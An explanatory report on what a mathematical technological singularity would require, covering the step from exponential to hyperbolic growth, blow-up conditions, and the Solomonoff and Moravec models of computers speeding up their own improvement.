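# What a technological singularity would require: improvement rates that themselves increase

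## What is a fractional improvement rate, and what does "singularity" mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology, especially machine intelligence, improves so fast that familiar ways of understanding human life stop working. The term comes from mathematics, where a quantity has a singularity at a point if it grows without bound as that point approaches. People who expect a technological singularity often start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, and feel that such a curve must eventually become vertical.

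A quantity that doubles on a fixed schedule improves by a fixed percentage each year, and it remains finite at every date. For it to become infinite by some date, the percentage itself has to rise without limit, and fast enough. Whether a technology could behave like that depends on two effects. Better tools speed up the next improvement, while the remaining problems get harder.

### Growth at a constant percentage

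A quantity's fractional growth rate is how fast it grows relative to its own size. For a technology, this is called the fractional improvement rate. For example, a savings account that pays 1% a year adds $1 to a balance of $100 and $100 to a balance of $10,000. The dollars added grow with the balance, but the fractional rate stays at 1%. If x is the quantity and dx/dt is how fast it changes, the fractional rate is g = (1/x)(dx/dt).

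When g is constant, growth is exponential: x(t) = x(0)·e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is then also constant, at 0.693/g (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP, January 2018), the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the 1% account as an example and put its doubling time at about 70 years. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

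Moore's law is the same kind of growth with a much larger g. Doubling every two years means multiplying by the square root of 2, or about 1.41, each year, which is a rise of 41%. The continuous rate g is lower, at 0.347 a year, because growth early in the year itself grows during the rest of it. After twenty years, ten doublings have multiplied the starting value by about a thousand, and after forty years it has grown by a factor of about a million. Growing by a factor of one followed by a hundred zeros would take about 664 years. Physical limits would intervene long before that, but even without them the value would be finite at every date.

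Exponential growth therefore does not by itself imply an explosion. In a follow-up post, Felten pointed out that his bank account grows exponentially but will never give him a "wealth explosion".

An exponential also has no special point. Any stretch of the curve is an earlier stretch of the same length multiplied by a constant. Under Moore's law, for example, the years 2000 to 2020 repeat 1980 to 2000 with a thousand times as many components. Without numbers on the vertical axis, nobody could tell which twenty years a graph shows. Yet people see a bend when the curve is drawn on ordinary axes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, that information technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", after which the trend turns explosive.

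Kevin Kelly objected the following year in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. Wherever you end the graph of an exponential, the last stretch looks almost vertical. If you extend the graph by ten years and shrink it to fit the page, that stretch looks nearly flat, and the new last stretch looks steep. Kelly also criticized a chart of major events in the history of life and technology that uses logarithmic scales on both axes and measures time in years before the present. Events on any such chart appear to accelerate towards "now", and Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 with the same result.

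In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that extending a straight line on that sort of chart isn't valid, and that "an exponential looks the same everywhere". In his defence, he argued that the same number of doublings can have different consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million and changed the world.

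This is a fair reply, but it makes the turning point depend on a threshold outside the curve. In Kurzweil's parable in *The Six Epochs*, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner goes on holiday. Seven doublings later (a factor of 128), the lake is full and the fish are dead. The last doublings matter because of the size of the lake. In a lake a thousand times larger, the same growth would take ten more doublings to fill it. An exponential can carry a technology across an important threshold, but the date depends on where the threshold lies.

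### What Moore wrote

Gordon Moore's original claim was narrower than the law that now bears his name. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them, until too many chips come out defective. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He expected the rate to continue in the short term, "if not to increase". Beyond that, he saw no reason it would not stay nearly constant for at least ten years.

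The rate did hold for those ten years, but Moore then forecast a slower one. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth of the first sixteen years into three sources. Annual doubling since 1959 amounted to a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips had contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called device and circuit cleverness, chiefly packing components into space that earlier designs had wasted. He thought this third source could yield at most another factor of four. With the other two continuing as before, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The first revision of Moore's law therefore halved g, from 0.693 to 0.347.

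Neither paper contains the popular claim that computer speed doubles every 18 months. That figure came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, who reasoned that chips were gaining clock speed as well as components. It describes speed rather than the number of components, and its rate differs from Moore's. Felten used the 18-month figure, which gives 33 doublings over fifty years, or roughly a ten-billion-fold gain. Doubling every two years gives 25 doublings, or about a 34-million-fold gain.

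| What grows | Increase per year | g (per year) | Doubling time | Multiple after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings at 1% | 1% | 0.010 | 70 years | 1.2 |
| An economy at 3% | 3% | 0.030 | 23 years | 1.8 |
| Components per chip (Moore, 1975) | 41% | 0.347 | 2 years | about 1,000 |
| Computer speed, popular version | 59% | 0.462 | 18 months | about 10,000 |
| Components per chip (Moore, 1965) | 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | about 1 million |

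Every row is exponential, and none of them ever reaches infinity.

### The meanings of "singularity"

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay on his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He gave the idea only that one sentence and proposed no mechanism or law of growth.

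In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The passage describes a feedback loop but doesn't specify its speed. Each machine might improve on the last by a constant percentage, by a growing one, or by less each time.

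The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. He wrote that once intelligence greater than human drives progress, "our old models must be discarded", and he described science-fiction writers who already felt an opaque wall across the future. He expected the singularity within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He also called the runaway "exponential", although strictly exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time.

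*The Six Epochs* defines Kurzweil's singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil estimated that the pace of fundamental change was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He wrote that growth rates would, strictly speaking, remain finite. He later explained that his metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider cannot see, and not to infinity.

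Credit for the singularity depends on whether one means the word or the idea. Good described the feedback loop without using the word. According to Felten, Vinge was the first to call Good's explosion a singularity. Others credit Vinge with the term, but Ulam used it in print 35 years before Vinge's 1993 essay.

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature. Some need no acceleration. Superintelligence might emerge, or the future might become unpredictable, even if machine ability rises at a constant rate past a fixed human level. A "phase transition" to a new form of organisation is a change in kind. Self-improving technology and the intelligence explosion are feedback loops whose speed is unstated, and "accelerating change" covers exponential growth and anything faster. In a "complexity disaster", growing interconnection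 raises both the payoffs and the instability until a crisis ends the process. Another meaning places the singularity at the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth starts to slow, which is nearly the reverse of the popular picture.

The ninth meaning is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg noted that few people, if any, find this plausible. The one possible exception he could think of was the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which an infinite amount of information accumulates as a collapsing universe reaches its end.

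### Why test a claim that almost nobody makes

This report nevertheless tests the ninth meaning, partly because it is more precise. An equation either gives an infinite value at a finite date or does not, but "so rapid that it transforms human life" has no agreed threshold. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defends the literal definition for this reason, and adds that a model with a singularity can still describe growth accurately over a limited interval.

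The better reason is that an infinity in a model can be a sign that the model is wrong. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of early models of the atom. Physicists first pictured electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the sun. A short calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, leaving an infinitely strong attraction across an infinitely small distance. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the following decades quantum theory replaced it.

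Hut infers that predictions of a technological singularity are equally wrong, which seems right as a claim about physical infinities. Moore's law, his example of a trend stretched too far, is a weaker illustration because exponential growth has no singularity. An exponential trend can fail in any year, and its formula doesn't indicate when. By contrast, a model with singular growth (growth that would pass every finite level before some date t*) has to stop being true by t* at the latest. If such a model fitted the data well and put t* in 2040, we could be sure that something would break the pattern before 2040, whether a physical limit, a shortage of some input or a reorganisation of the whole process.

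Sandberg similarly argues against economists who reject any growth model that allows infinite knowledge in finite time. They require the model to hold for all time, which is a strong requirement for a rough abstraction. The model may describe present and near-future growth well but stop being valid later, when factors it leaves out prevent knowledge from becoming infinite. He quotes a view of singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

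Showing that a literal, mathematical singularity won't happen would not rule out most of the other meanings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point to Felten in a comment under *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He said that growth rates will not rise forever, but that if they rose to 10% or 100% a year, most people would count that as a singularity. He has a point about how people use the word. This broad usage is also why the mathematical question needs separate treatment, since growth is still exponential, only faster, if g rises tenfold and then levels off.

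Felten said that a literal singularity would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking and eventually goes to zero. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this. He also doubted that much in the world grows super-exponentially, though Christiano disputed that.

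In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument before Felten by comparing an ordinary Moore's law with a version that becomes infinite. The essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* also objects that exponential curves have no singularities.

Rising g is necessary for a singularity but not sufficient. Kurzweil often found what he called "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Its doubling times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the quantity to become infinite by any finite date.

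## How must the fractional rate rise to produce a singularity?

When the percentage changes from year to year, total growth comes from adding up the fractional rate over time. This works because g is the speed at which the natural logarithm of x rises: (1/x)(dx/dt) = d(log x)/dt. Adding up g from time 0 to time t gives the total rise in log x, and undoing the logarithm gives

x(t) = x(0)·exp(∫ g dt),

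where exp(y) means e^y and the integral ∫ g dt is the area under the graph of g between 0 and t. Each 0.693 of area is one doubling.

The exponential of a finite number is finite, so x becomes infinite at a date t* only if the area under g up to t* is infinite. This means x must double infinitely many times before t*. A rate can rise forever without meeting this condition.

### Rates set by the calendar

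With a constant g the area is a rectangle, g times t, and it is finite at every date.

If g rises only to a ceiling, growth eventually becomes exponential again and there is no singularity. Suppose the rate in Moore's law climbed steadily from 0.347 to 3.47 a year over ten years and then stayed there. Chips would improve about 190-million-fold in that decade, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law. After that they would double every ten weeks or so, which is still exponential growth.

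The fractional rate g can rise without limit and still not produce a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If g keeps rising by 0.1 a month, the area under its graph after t months is a triangle of size 0.05t², and x grows as exp(0.05t²). The gain is about 1,300-fold after one year and 3 trillion-fold after two. After five years x doubles every three and a half days. But x is still finite at every date, and Ord warns that anyone used to the standard economic models could mistake such figures for the start of a singularity.

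The same holds if g itself grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. If g starts at the Moore's law rate and doubles every ten years, x grows by a factor of 148 in ten years, a factor with 68 digits in fifty years, and one with more than 2,200 digits in a century, but it remains finite.

For the area under g to be infinite by a finite date, g has to become infinite at that date. The simplest rate that works is g = 1/(t* − t). If t* is ten years away, g is 10% a year at the start, 20% after five years and 100% after nine. The area up to time t is log(t*/(t* − t)), so x(t) = x(0)·t*/(t* − t), which is a hyperbola. x doubles after 5 years, again after 7.5 and again after 8.75, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Ray Solomonoff derived the same halving of doubling times in 1985 for computers that speed up their own improvement. Growth is unimpressive for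 most of the ten years. After nine years x has grown tenfold, while Moore's law would have produced a factor of 23.

Even a rate that becomes infinite may not produce a singularity. Let g = 1/√(t* − t), with t* four years away. This rate becomes infinite at t*, but it rises so late that the total area under it is only 2√t*, or 4. The quantity therefore reaches e^4, or about 55, times its starting value at t*, an increase that takes eleven and a half years under Moore's law. More generally, for any positive c, the area under a rate of the form c/(t* − t)^p is infinite if and only if p is at least 1.

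In his post for Princeton CITP, Felten wrote that the mathematical term "singularity" applies when a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity. The weakness of this definition is that the square-root case meets it even though x never exceeds 55 times its starting value. Felten's other test, a doubling time that goes to zero, has the same weakness.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) counts an infinite slope as a kind of singularity too, but distinguishes it from "genuine blow up", where the level becomes infinite. Mathematicians call an infinite slope at a finite level quenching. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) gives a standard example, dx/dt = 1/(1 − x). Starting from 0, x reaches 1 after half a unit of time, where its slope becomes infinite and the equation stops making sense.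 This isn't singular growth in the sense defined earlier.

### Rates set by the level reached

Nothing so far explains why g would rise. Kurzweil offered a reason for his double exponential. In his model, as Sandberg describes it, knowledge grows in proportion to existing knowledge multiplied by the available computing resources, and those resources grow exponentially regardless of how much knowledge there is. Sandberg found it unclear why the growth of resources should be independent of knowledge. If knowledge helped to increase them, the model would have a singularity.

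Feedback of this kind makes g depend on x. The usual equation is dx/dt = k·x^r, where k is a constant and r is the returns exponent, so g = k·x^(r−1). With r = 2, each doubling of x doubles the fractional rate. With r = 1.1, each doubling raises it by 7%. With r = 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, and with r below 1, the rate falls as x rises.

The date of the singularity follows from watching g. Since g is proportional to x^(r−1), its own fractional growth rate is r − 1 times that of x, which means that dg/dt = (r − 1)·g². The reciprocal 1/g then changes at the rate −(1/g²)(dg/dt), which is just −(r − 1). So 1/g falls in a straight line from its starting value 1/g0. It reaches zero, where g is infinite, at

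t* = 1/((r − 1)·g0).

Before t*, g = 1/((r − 1)(t* − t)). This is the earlier hyperbolic rate multiplied by a constant, so the area under it up to t* is infinite and x becomes infinite at t*.

Any r above 1 produces a singularity in finite time. Under Moore's law, 1/g0 is 2.885 years. With r = 2, 1/g shrinks by a year every year, so the singularity arrives after 2.9 years. It arrives after 29 years with r = 1.1 and after 288 years with r = 1.01.

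These dates assume that k stays constant. If k declines, for example because funding dries up, x may never become infinite. *On the Distribution of Explosion Time of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2013) contains a test for growth that depends on both time and level, dx/dt = a(t)·b(x). x becomes infinite at a finite date if the integral of 1/b(x), from the starting level upwards, is smaller than the integral of a(t) over all future time. In the case r = 1.1, x becomes infinite after 29 years if k stays at its initial value, or after 67 years if k declines at 3% a year. If k declines at 5% a year, the total growth effect over all future time equals only 20 years at the initial k, and x levels off at about 135,000 times its starting value.

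Economists use the same formula for t*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They read Kurzweil as predicting Type I and Vinge as predicting Type II.

In one of the Type II examples given by Aghion and colleagues, machines do all the research, so the growth of ideas depends on the stock of capital as well as on existing ideas. Ideas in turn raise the output from which capital accumulates. They show that ideas grow at a faster percentage rate than capital, and that the product of the two rates equals a positive power of the stock of ideas. The growth rate of ideas must therefore exceed the square root of that power, which is also a positive power of the stock of ideas,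 so the model has a singularity.

The argument works because a quantity that grows at least as fast as one that reaches a singularity must reach one too. In the general version given by Jafari and colleagues, if growth is always at least k·x^r, with r above 1, the singularity comes no later than the t* in the formula.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, got there with a computer algebra program. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and started from x = 1. The solution is

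x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of merely 2, where n is 1, produced a singularity. As n grows and the exponent approaches 1, he wrote, the singularity "recedes farther and farther into the future, but never actually goes away". Only in the limit of infinite n does the formula turn into e^t.

### The blow-up condition

A power of x is only one possible law. For any law dx/dt = f(x), Ord works out the date directly. Climbing from x to x + dx takes a time dx/f(x), so the whole climb from the starting level x0 to infinity takes

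t* = ∫ dx/f(x), integrated from x0 to infinity.

Growth is singular if this integral converges to a finite number; if it diverges, x takes forever to reach infinity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f(x) has to be positive at every level from x0 up, because x cannot grow past a level where it isn't. The condition is old and is usually called Osgood's test, the name used in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010), which applies it to cracks spreading in rigid surfaces.

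The integral is easier to picture as a sum of doubling times. Growth is singular if all the doubling times add up to a finite total. Under a power law with r above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, so the total is finite.

If dx/dt = x·log x and x starts above 1, the fractional rate is log x, which eventually passes every fixed level, so growth is super-exponential. But log x rises by the same amount with each doubling, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows past every limit, though extremely slowly. If the doublings take two years, one year, eight months, six months, and so on, the 83rd ends about ten years after the start and the 12,367th after about twenty. Yet at the third doubling, this schedule is only two months behind Felten's halving series, which ends after four years.

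The exact solution of dx/dt = x·log x is x(t) = x0^(e^t), a double exponential. Moravec had found this borderline in 2003, using 1 + log x in place of log x so that he could start from x = 1. His law x·(1 + log x) has no singularity, but squaring the bracket changes the solution to exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. He then multiplied in the logarithm of the logarithm, and then the logarithm of that. Each new factor added another layer of exponentials to the solution but did not produce a singularity. He wondered what the limit of the sequence might be, a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". Ord lists the same family of laws and notes that raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes growth singular.

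*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two quick checks that are enough for most purposes. A singularity requires f(x)/x to go to infinity, and it is certain if f(x) grows at least as fast as x raised to some fixed power greater than 1. The law x·log x meets the first condition but not the second, so these checks don't settle whether it produces a singularity.

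| Law: dx/dt = | Successive doublings | x over time, roughly | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | each takes 41% longer | t² | No |
| x | all take equally long | e^t | No |
| x·log x | the nth takes about 1/n | e^(e^t) | No |
| x·(log x)² | the nth takes about 1/n² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| x^1.1 | each is 7% shorter | 1/(t* − t)^10 | Yes |
| x² | each takes half as long | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^x | they shrink ever faster | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

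Growth can reach a singularity without being hyperbolic. If dx/dt = x·(log x)², x outgrows every hyperbola as time approaches t*. If dx/dt = e^x, x lags behind every hyperbola near t* but still reaches infinity at t*, with nearly all of its growth occurring just before then.

A singularity also remains when progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, whereas super-exponential growth may not. If x becomes infinite at t*, so does log x. But exp(0.05t²) grows super-exponentially, while its logarithm, 0.05t², grows more slowly than any exponential. As Ord points out, two people who measure the same progress on ordinary and logarithmic scales can therefore disagree about whether it is super-exponential, but not about whether it has a singularity.

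### The knife-edge objection

If r could take any value, exponential growth would seem very unlikely, because it requires r to be exactly 1. A higher r gives a singularity, and a lower one gives a falling growth rate. Economists call this a knife edge. The essay *hard takeoff* applies the idea to self-improving AI and argues that a gradual rise is unlikely, because only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would take the system through the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader objected that the same essay says nobody can predict the trajectory quantitatively, given the jumps and bottlenecks along the way. This is a good objection, because someone who doesn't know the law of growth has little basis for calling one class of laws improbable.

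The knife-edge argument assumes that f is a power of x and that the exponent could have taken any value. Ord thinks the conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. If f might have some other form, x·log x has a chance of being right. Ord suggests it might arise if x AI researchers work on improving AI and each contributes in proportion to log x, because each benefits a little from the others' work.

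Ord acknowledges that Kurzweil made a similar case in 2003. Kurzweil valued a network of n users at n log n, or log n for each user, and preferred this form partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. That is a weak reason, since a singular model can hold until a limit is reached. The argument from shared benefits is better, although it is still only a sketch. Ord concedes that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push a technology out of it.

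Growiec (2010) argues in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* that any exact growth pattern, whether exponential or an S-curve, imposes at least one knife-edge condition on the model behind it. Yet real economies seem to have met such a condition for a long time. Horii (2023) points out in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that income per person has grown at a very stable rate for decades in most developed countries, although existing theories typically need a knife-edge assumption to explain this, and detailed observations have yet to confirm that assumption. Someone who dismissed knife-edge conditions as improbable coincidences would not have expected such stable growth.

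Some economists have defended r = 1 on principle, and Sandberg criticised them for requiring a model to hold for all time. In the paper he describes, knowledge must not become infinite at a finite future date or have been zero at a finite past date. An exponent above 1 breaks the first rule and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, so only exponential growth, r = 1, is left.

The objection also exaggerates how exact r has to be. If x starts out doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, then with r = 1 it grows by a factor of about 1,020 in twenty years and the doubling time stays the same. With r = 0.99, the factor is about 810 and the doubling time lengthens to 2.14 years. With r = 1.01, the factor is about 1,320 and the doubling time shortens to 1.86 years. Most people would call any of these curves exponential. The differences become dramatic only over centuries, and something else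 is likely to have changed long before then.

### Returns measured over a limited range

In practice, people have to estimate r by checking how the speed of improvement changes with the level reached. The local measure is the elasticity, the percentage by which dx/dt rises when x rises by 1%. Under a power law it equals r at every level, so an elasticity reliably above 1 would imply a singularity. Jafari and colleagues propose that operators estimate the elasticity from logs of power use, bandwidth and benchmark scores, then use the result to warn of runaway growth or to help certify that there is no danger of it.

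Ord concludes that no such measurement can establish whether a singularity will occur. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, and data cover only a finite range. Suppose f(x) = √x + x²/10^12, and researchers have measured f for x from 1 to a million. At a million, the squared term is a thousandth of the square-root term, so they find an elasticity of 0.50 and a fractional rate that has fallen throughout the range. Above a hundred million, the squared term is the larger one, and x becomes infinite at a finite date. Or suppose f(x) = x²·(1 − x/10^9). Over the same measured range, the elasticity is almost exactly 2, which would produce a singularity if it continued, but x levels off at a billion.

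Even an elasticity above 1 at every level of x doesn't guarantee a singularity. If x grows at the rate x·log x, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log x, which is always above 1, but there is no singularity. Multiplying that growth rate by x^(−0.01) adds a drag that reduces it by only 7% over a thousandfold rise in x, but the fractional rate then rises only until x is about 10^43 and falls from then on. Multiplying by x^0.01 instead produces a singularity. Nobody could distinguish between these laws using a few decades of noisy data.

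The theorem that Jafari and colleagues rely on is sound, since it requires growth of at least k·x^r at all higher levels. Their test uses a slope measured in the past instead of this condition. They also wrongly treat the elasticity as unaffected by the choice of scale for the capability index. Exponential growth has an elasticity of exactly 1, but adding 10 to every reading makes the elasticity 2 when the new index stands at 20.

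Ord would still take a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for singular growth, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the time for each round of improvement can fall. If the values are close to the boundary, he expects the outcome to be extremely hard to predict, because measurements of AI capability are rough and small differences in the law lead to completely different futures.

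## How could faster computers speed up their own improvement?

A slope measured in the past can't show whether r will stay above 1, but it helps to know what could raise it that high. For computers, the obvious candidate is chip design, since engineers design each generation of chips using computers that run on the previous one.

### From one chip to the next

A chip starts as a written specification. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware language, simulate it to find mistakes, and run software that turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. They then send the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes the masks that print the pattern on silicon, processes the wafers and tests the chips. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge design at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months, even with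 hundreds of engineers.

A faster computer helps wherever engineers wait for a result. If a simulation takes an hour instead of a night, they can fix any mistakes it reveals the same morning. Chip layout software can try more arrangements before the deadline. The next chip then arrives a little earlier or performs a little better, and engineers use it to run simulations for its successor. If each round shortens the next, the doubling time keeps falling and the improvement rate, g, keeps rising.

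Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, explored the strength of this effect with a thought experiment about Intel. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would accelerate if they had sealed machines from 2018. He said he couldn't answer because he didn't work at Intel, but he thought two extreme answers were far off. One was that engineers with 1998 computers would add only as many transistors a year as engineers did in 1998. The other was that engineers with 2018 computers would double the count every 1.8 months until they caught up. Both answers assume that research speed closely follows computer speed, but engineers also spend time thinking, arguing and waiting for factories, which better computers don't directly speed up.

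### Solomonoff's model

The loop is much stronger if machines replace the engineers. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reposts the opening of Yudkowsky's argument about that case. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. If the researchers are programs, they do two years of research in one calendar year after the first doubling, and in six months after the second. This is Felten's series, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years and corresponds to r = 2 in the power law.

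Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, had published a gentler version in 1985, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, in which machines join the human researchers instead of replacing them. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years. In his model, once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, research goes twice as fast and a doubling takes two years.

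His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, with c = 1 at the start, when all its members are human. Let x be the computing power per dollar, also 1 at the start. Then

dc/dt = R·x and d(log x)/dt = A·c.

The first equation describes buying artificial researchers at a constant rate of spending, R. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human research community. In the second equation, the fractional improvement rate of computers is proportional to the number of researchers, and A = 0.173 gives the four-year doubling when c is 1.

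Dividing one equation by the other shows how x depends on c, and substituting that back leaves a single equation:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

If R is zero, c stays at 1 and computers improve exponentially. For any positive R, the squared term eventually dominates and c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are about a tenth of a year too long. Cutting the budget from R = 1 to R = 0.01 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

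Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1. Successive doublings of x would then take about 3.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 1.1 years, each about 30% shorter than the last. The doubling times shrink more slowly than in Yudkowsky's version because the artificial researchers run on machines bought over many years, some at old prices. Late in the process, c grows only as the square root of x, so r is about 1.5.

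Like Hut after him, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations break down. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, but anyone who distrusts the equations near the infinity should also distrust that growth. In the middle case, c reaches 10 only about fourteen months before the infinity and 100 only about six weeks before. By then a dollar must buy about 8,700 times as much computing power as at the start, whereas the old trend would have given less than seven times as much.

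The model works without fully automated research or a growing budget, but it holds A constant, which assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If the remaining problems get harder, A falls. Solomonoff called the continued fall in computing costs the critical part of his equations. That fall had lasted only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and his expectation that more would be discovered rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

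The model also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much. Solomonoff came to think this was too cautious for machines. Two human scientists share ideas through speech, which conveys limited information, but the parts of one large machine could have access to everything in one another. In an afterthought to the essay, he wrote that he might have overestimated by a factor of at least 3 to 10 how large a machine would need to be to match the community, and underestimated the cost of brain-scale hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. Later economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they partly duplicate one another's work.

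The equations also leave out delays. In them, a discovery lowers the price of computers immediately, and money spent adds working researchers the same day, with no time needed to build factories or make wafers. This omission hardly matters while a doubling takes three years, but matters a great deal when one takes a week.

### How much speed does knowledge buy?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (February 1999), Moravec used the world's knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V, instead of Solomonoff's count of researchers. He first assumed V = exp(W), which means each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor.

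Assume that computer speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W, so V = e^W. If a fixed number of people work unaided at a steady pace, knowledge grows at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Since dV/dW = V, this gives dV/dt = V². The solution is V = −1/t, which becomes infinite as t rises to zero.

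Moravec considered a mixture most realistic, with people working at their old pace while computers contribute more and more. This gives dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution is

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

Long before t = 0, this growth looks almost the same as Moore's law. If speed at first doubles every two years, then about seven years before the singularity computers contribute a tenth as much to the research as people do, and the doubling time has fallen only from 24 months to 22. Computers match the human contribution two years before the singularity, when the doubling time is 12 months. Under these equations, people would see little sign of the singularity until computers were doing a large share of the research.

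Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations whose gains multiply. A better sorting algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, a simpler processor design gets twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new kind of circuit fits twice the gates into the same space. But a lot of new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computation.

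He therefore weakened the link between knowledge (W) and speed (V) to see when the singularity would disappear. It still occurred with V = exp(√W) and even with V = exp(W^(1/4)). It disappeared with V = W, because knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself. But it returned with V = W², which he justified by supposing that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing, the solution in this case is W = tan(t) and V = tan²(t). Starting from no knowledge at t = 0, computers catch up with people at t = π/4, halfway to the singularity at t = π/2.

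Expressing each assumption as a law for V alone shows what changes. The table covers the case in which computers do all the work.

| Speed and knowledge | Growth of speed | r | Each doubling of speed takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | dV/dt = V² | 2 | half as long as the last | singularity |
| V = W² | dV/dt = 2·V^1.5 | 1.5 | 29% less time than the last | singularity |
| V = W | dV/dt = V | 1 | as long as the last | exponential growth |

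More generally, V = W^p gives r = 2 − 1/p, so any p above 1 is enough. Moravec's case, V = W², has the same r as the late stage of Solomonoff's model, although they reached it by different arguments.

Kurzweil discussed these equations by letter with Moravec and Vinge, but he preferred to assume that computer speed is merely proportional to knowledge. That assumption alone gives exponential growth. He gets double exponential growth by adding that growing resources also multiply the rate of discovery.

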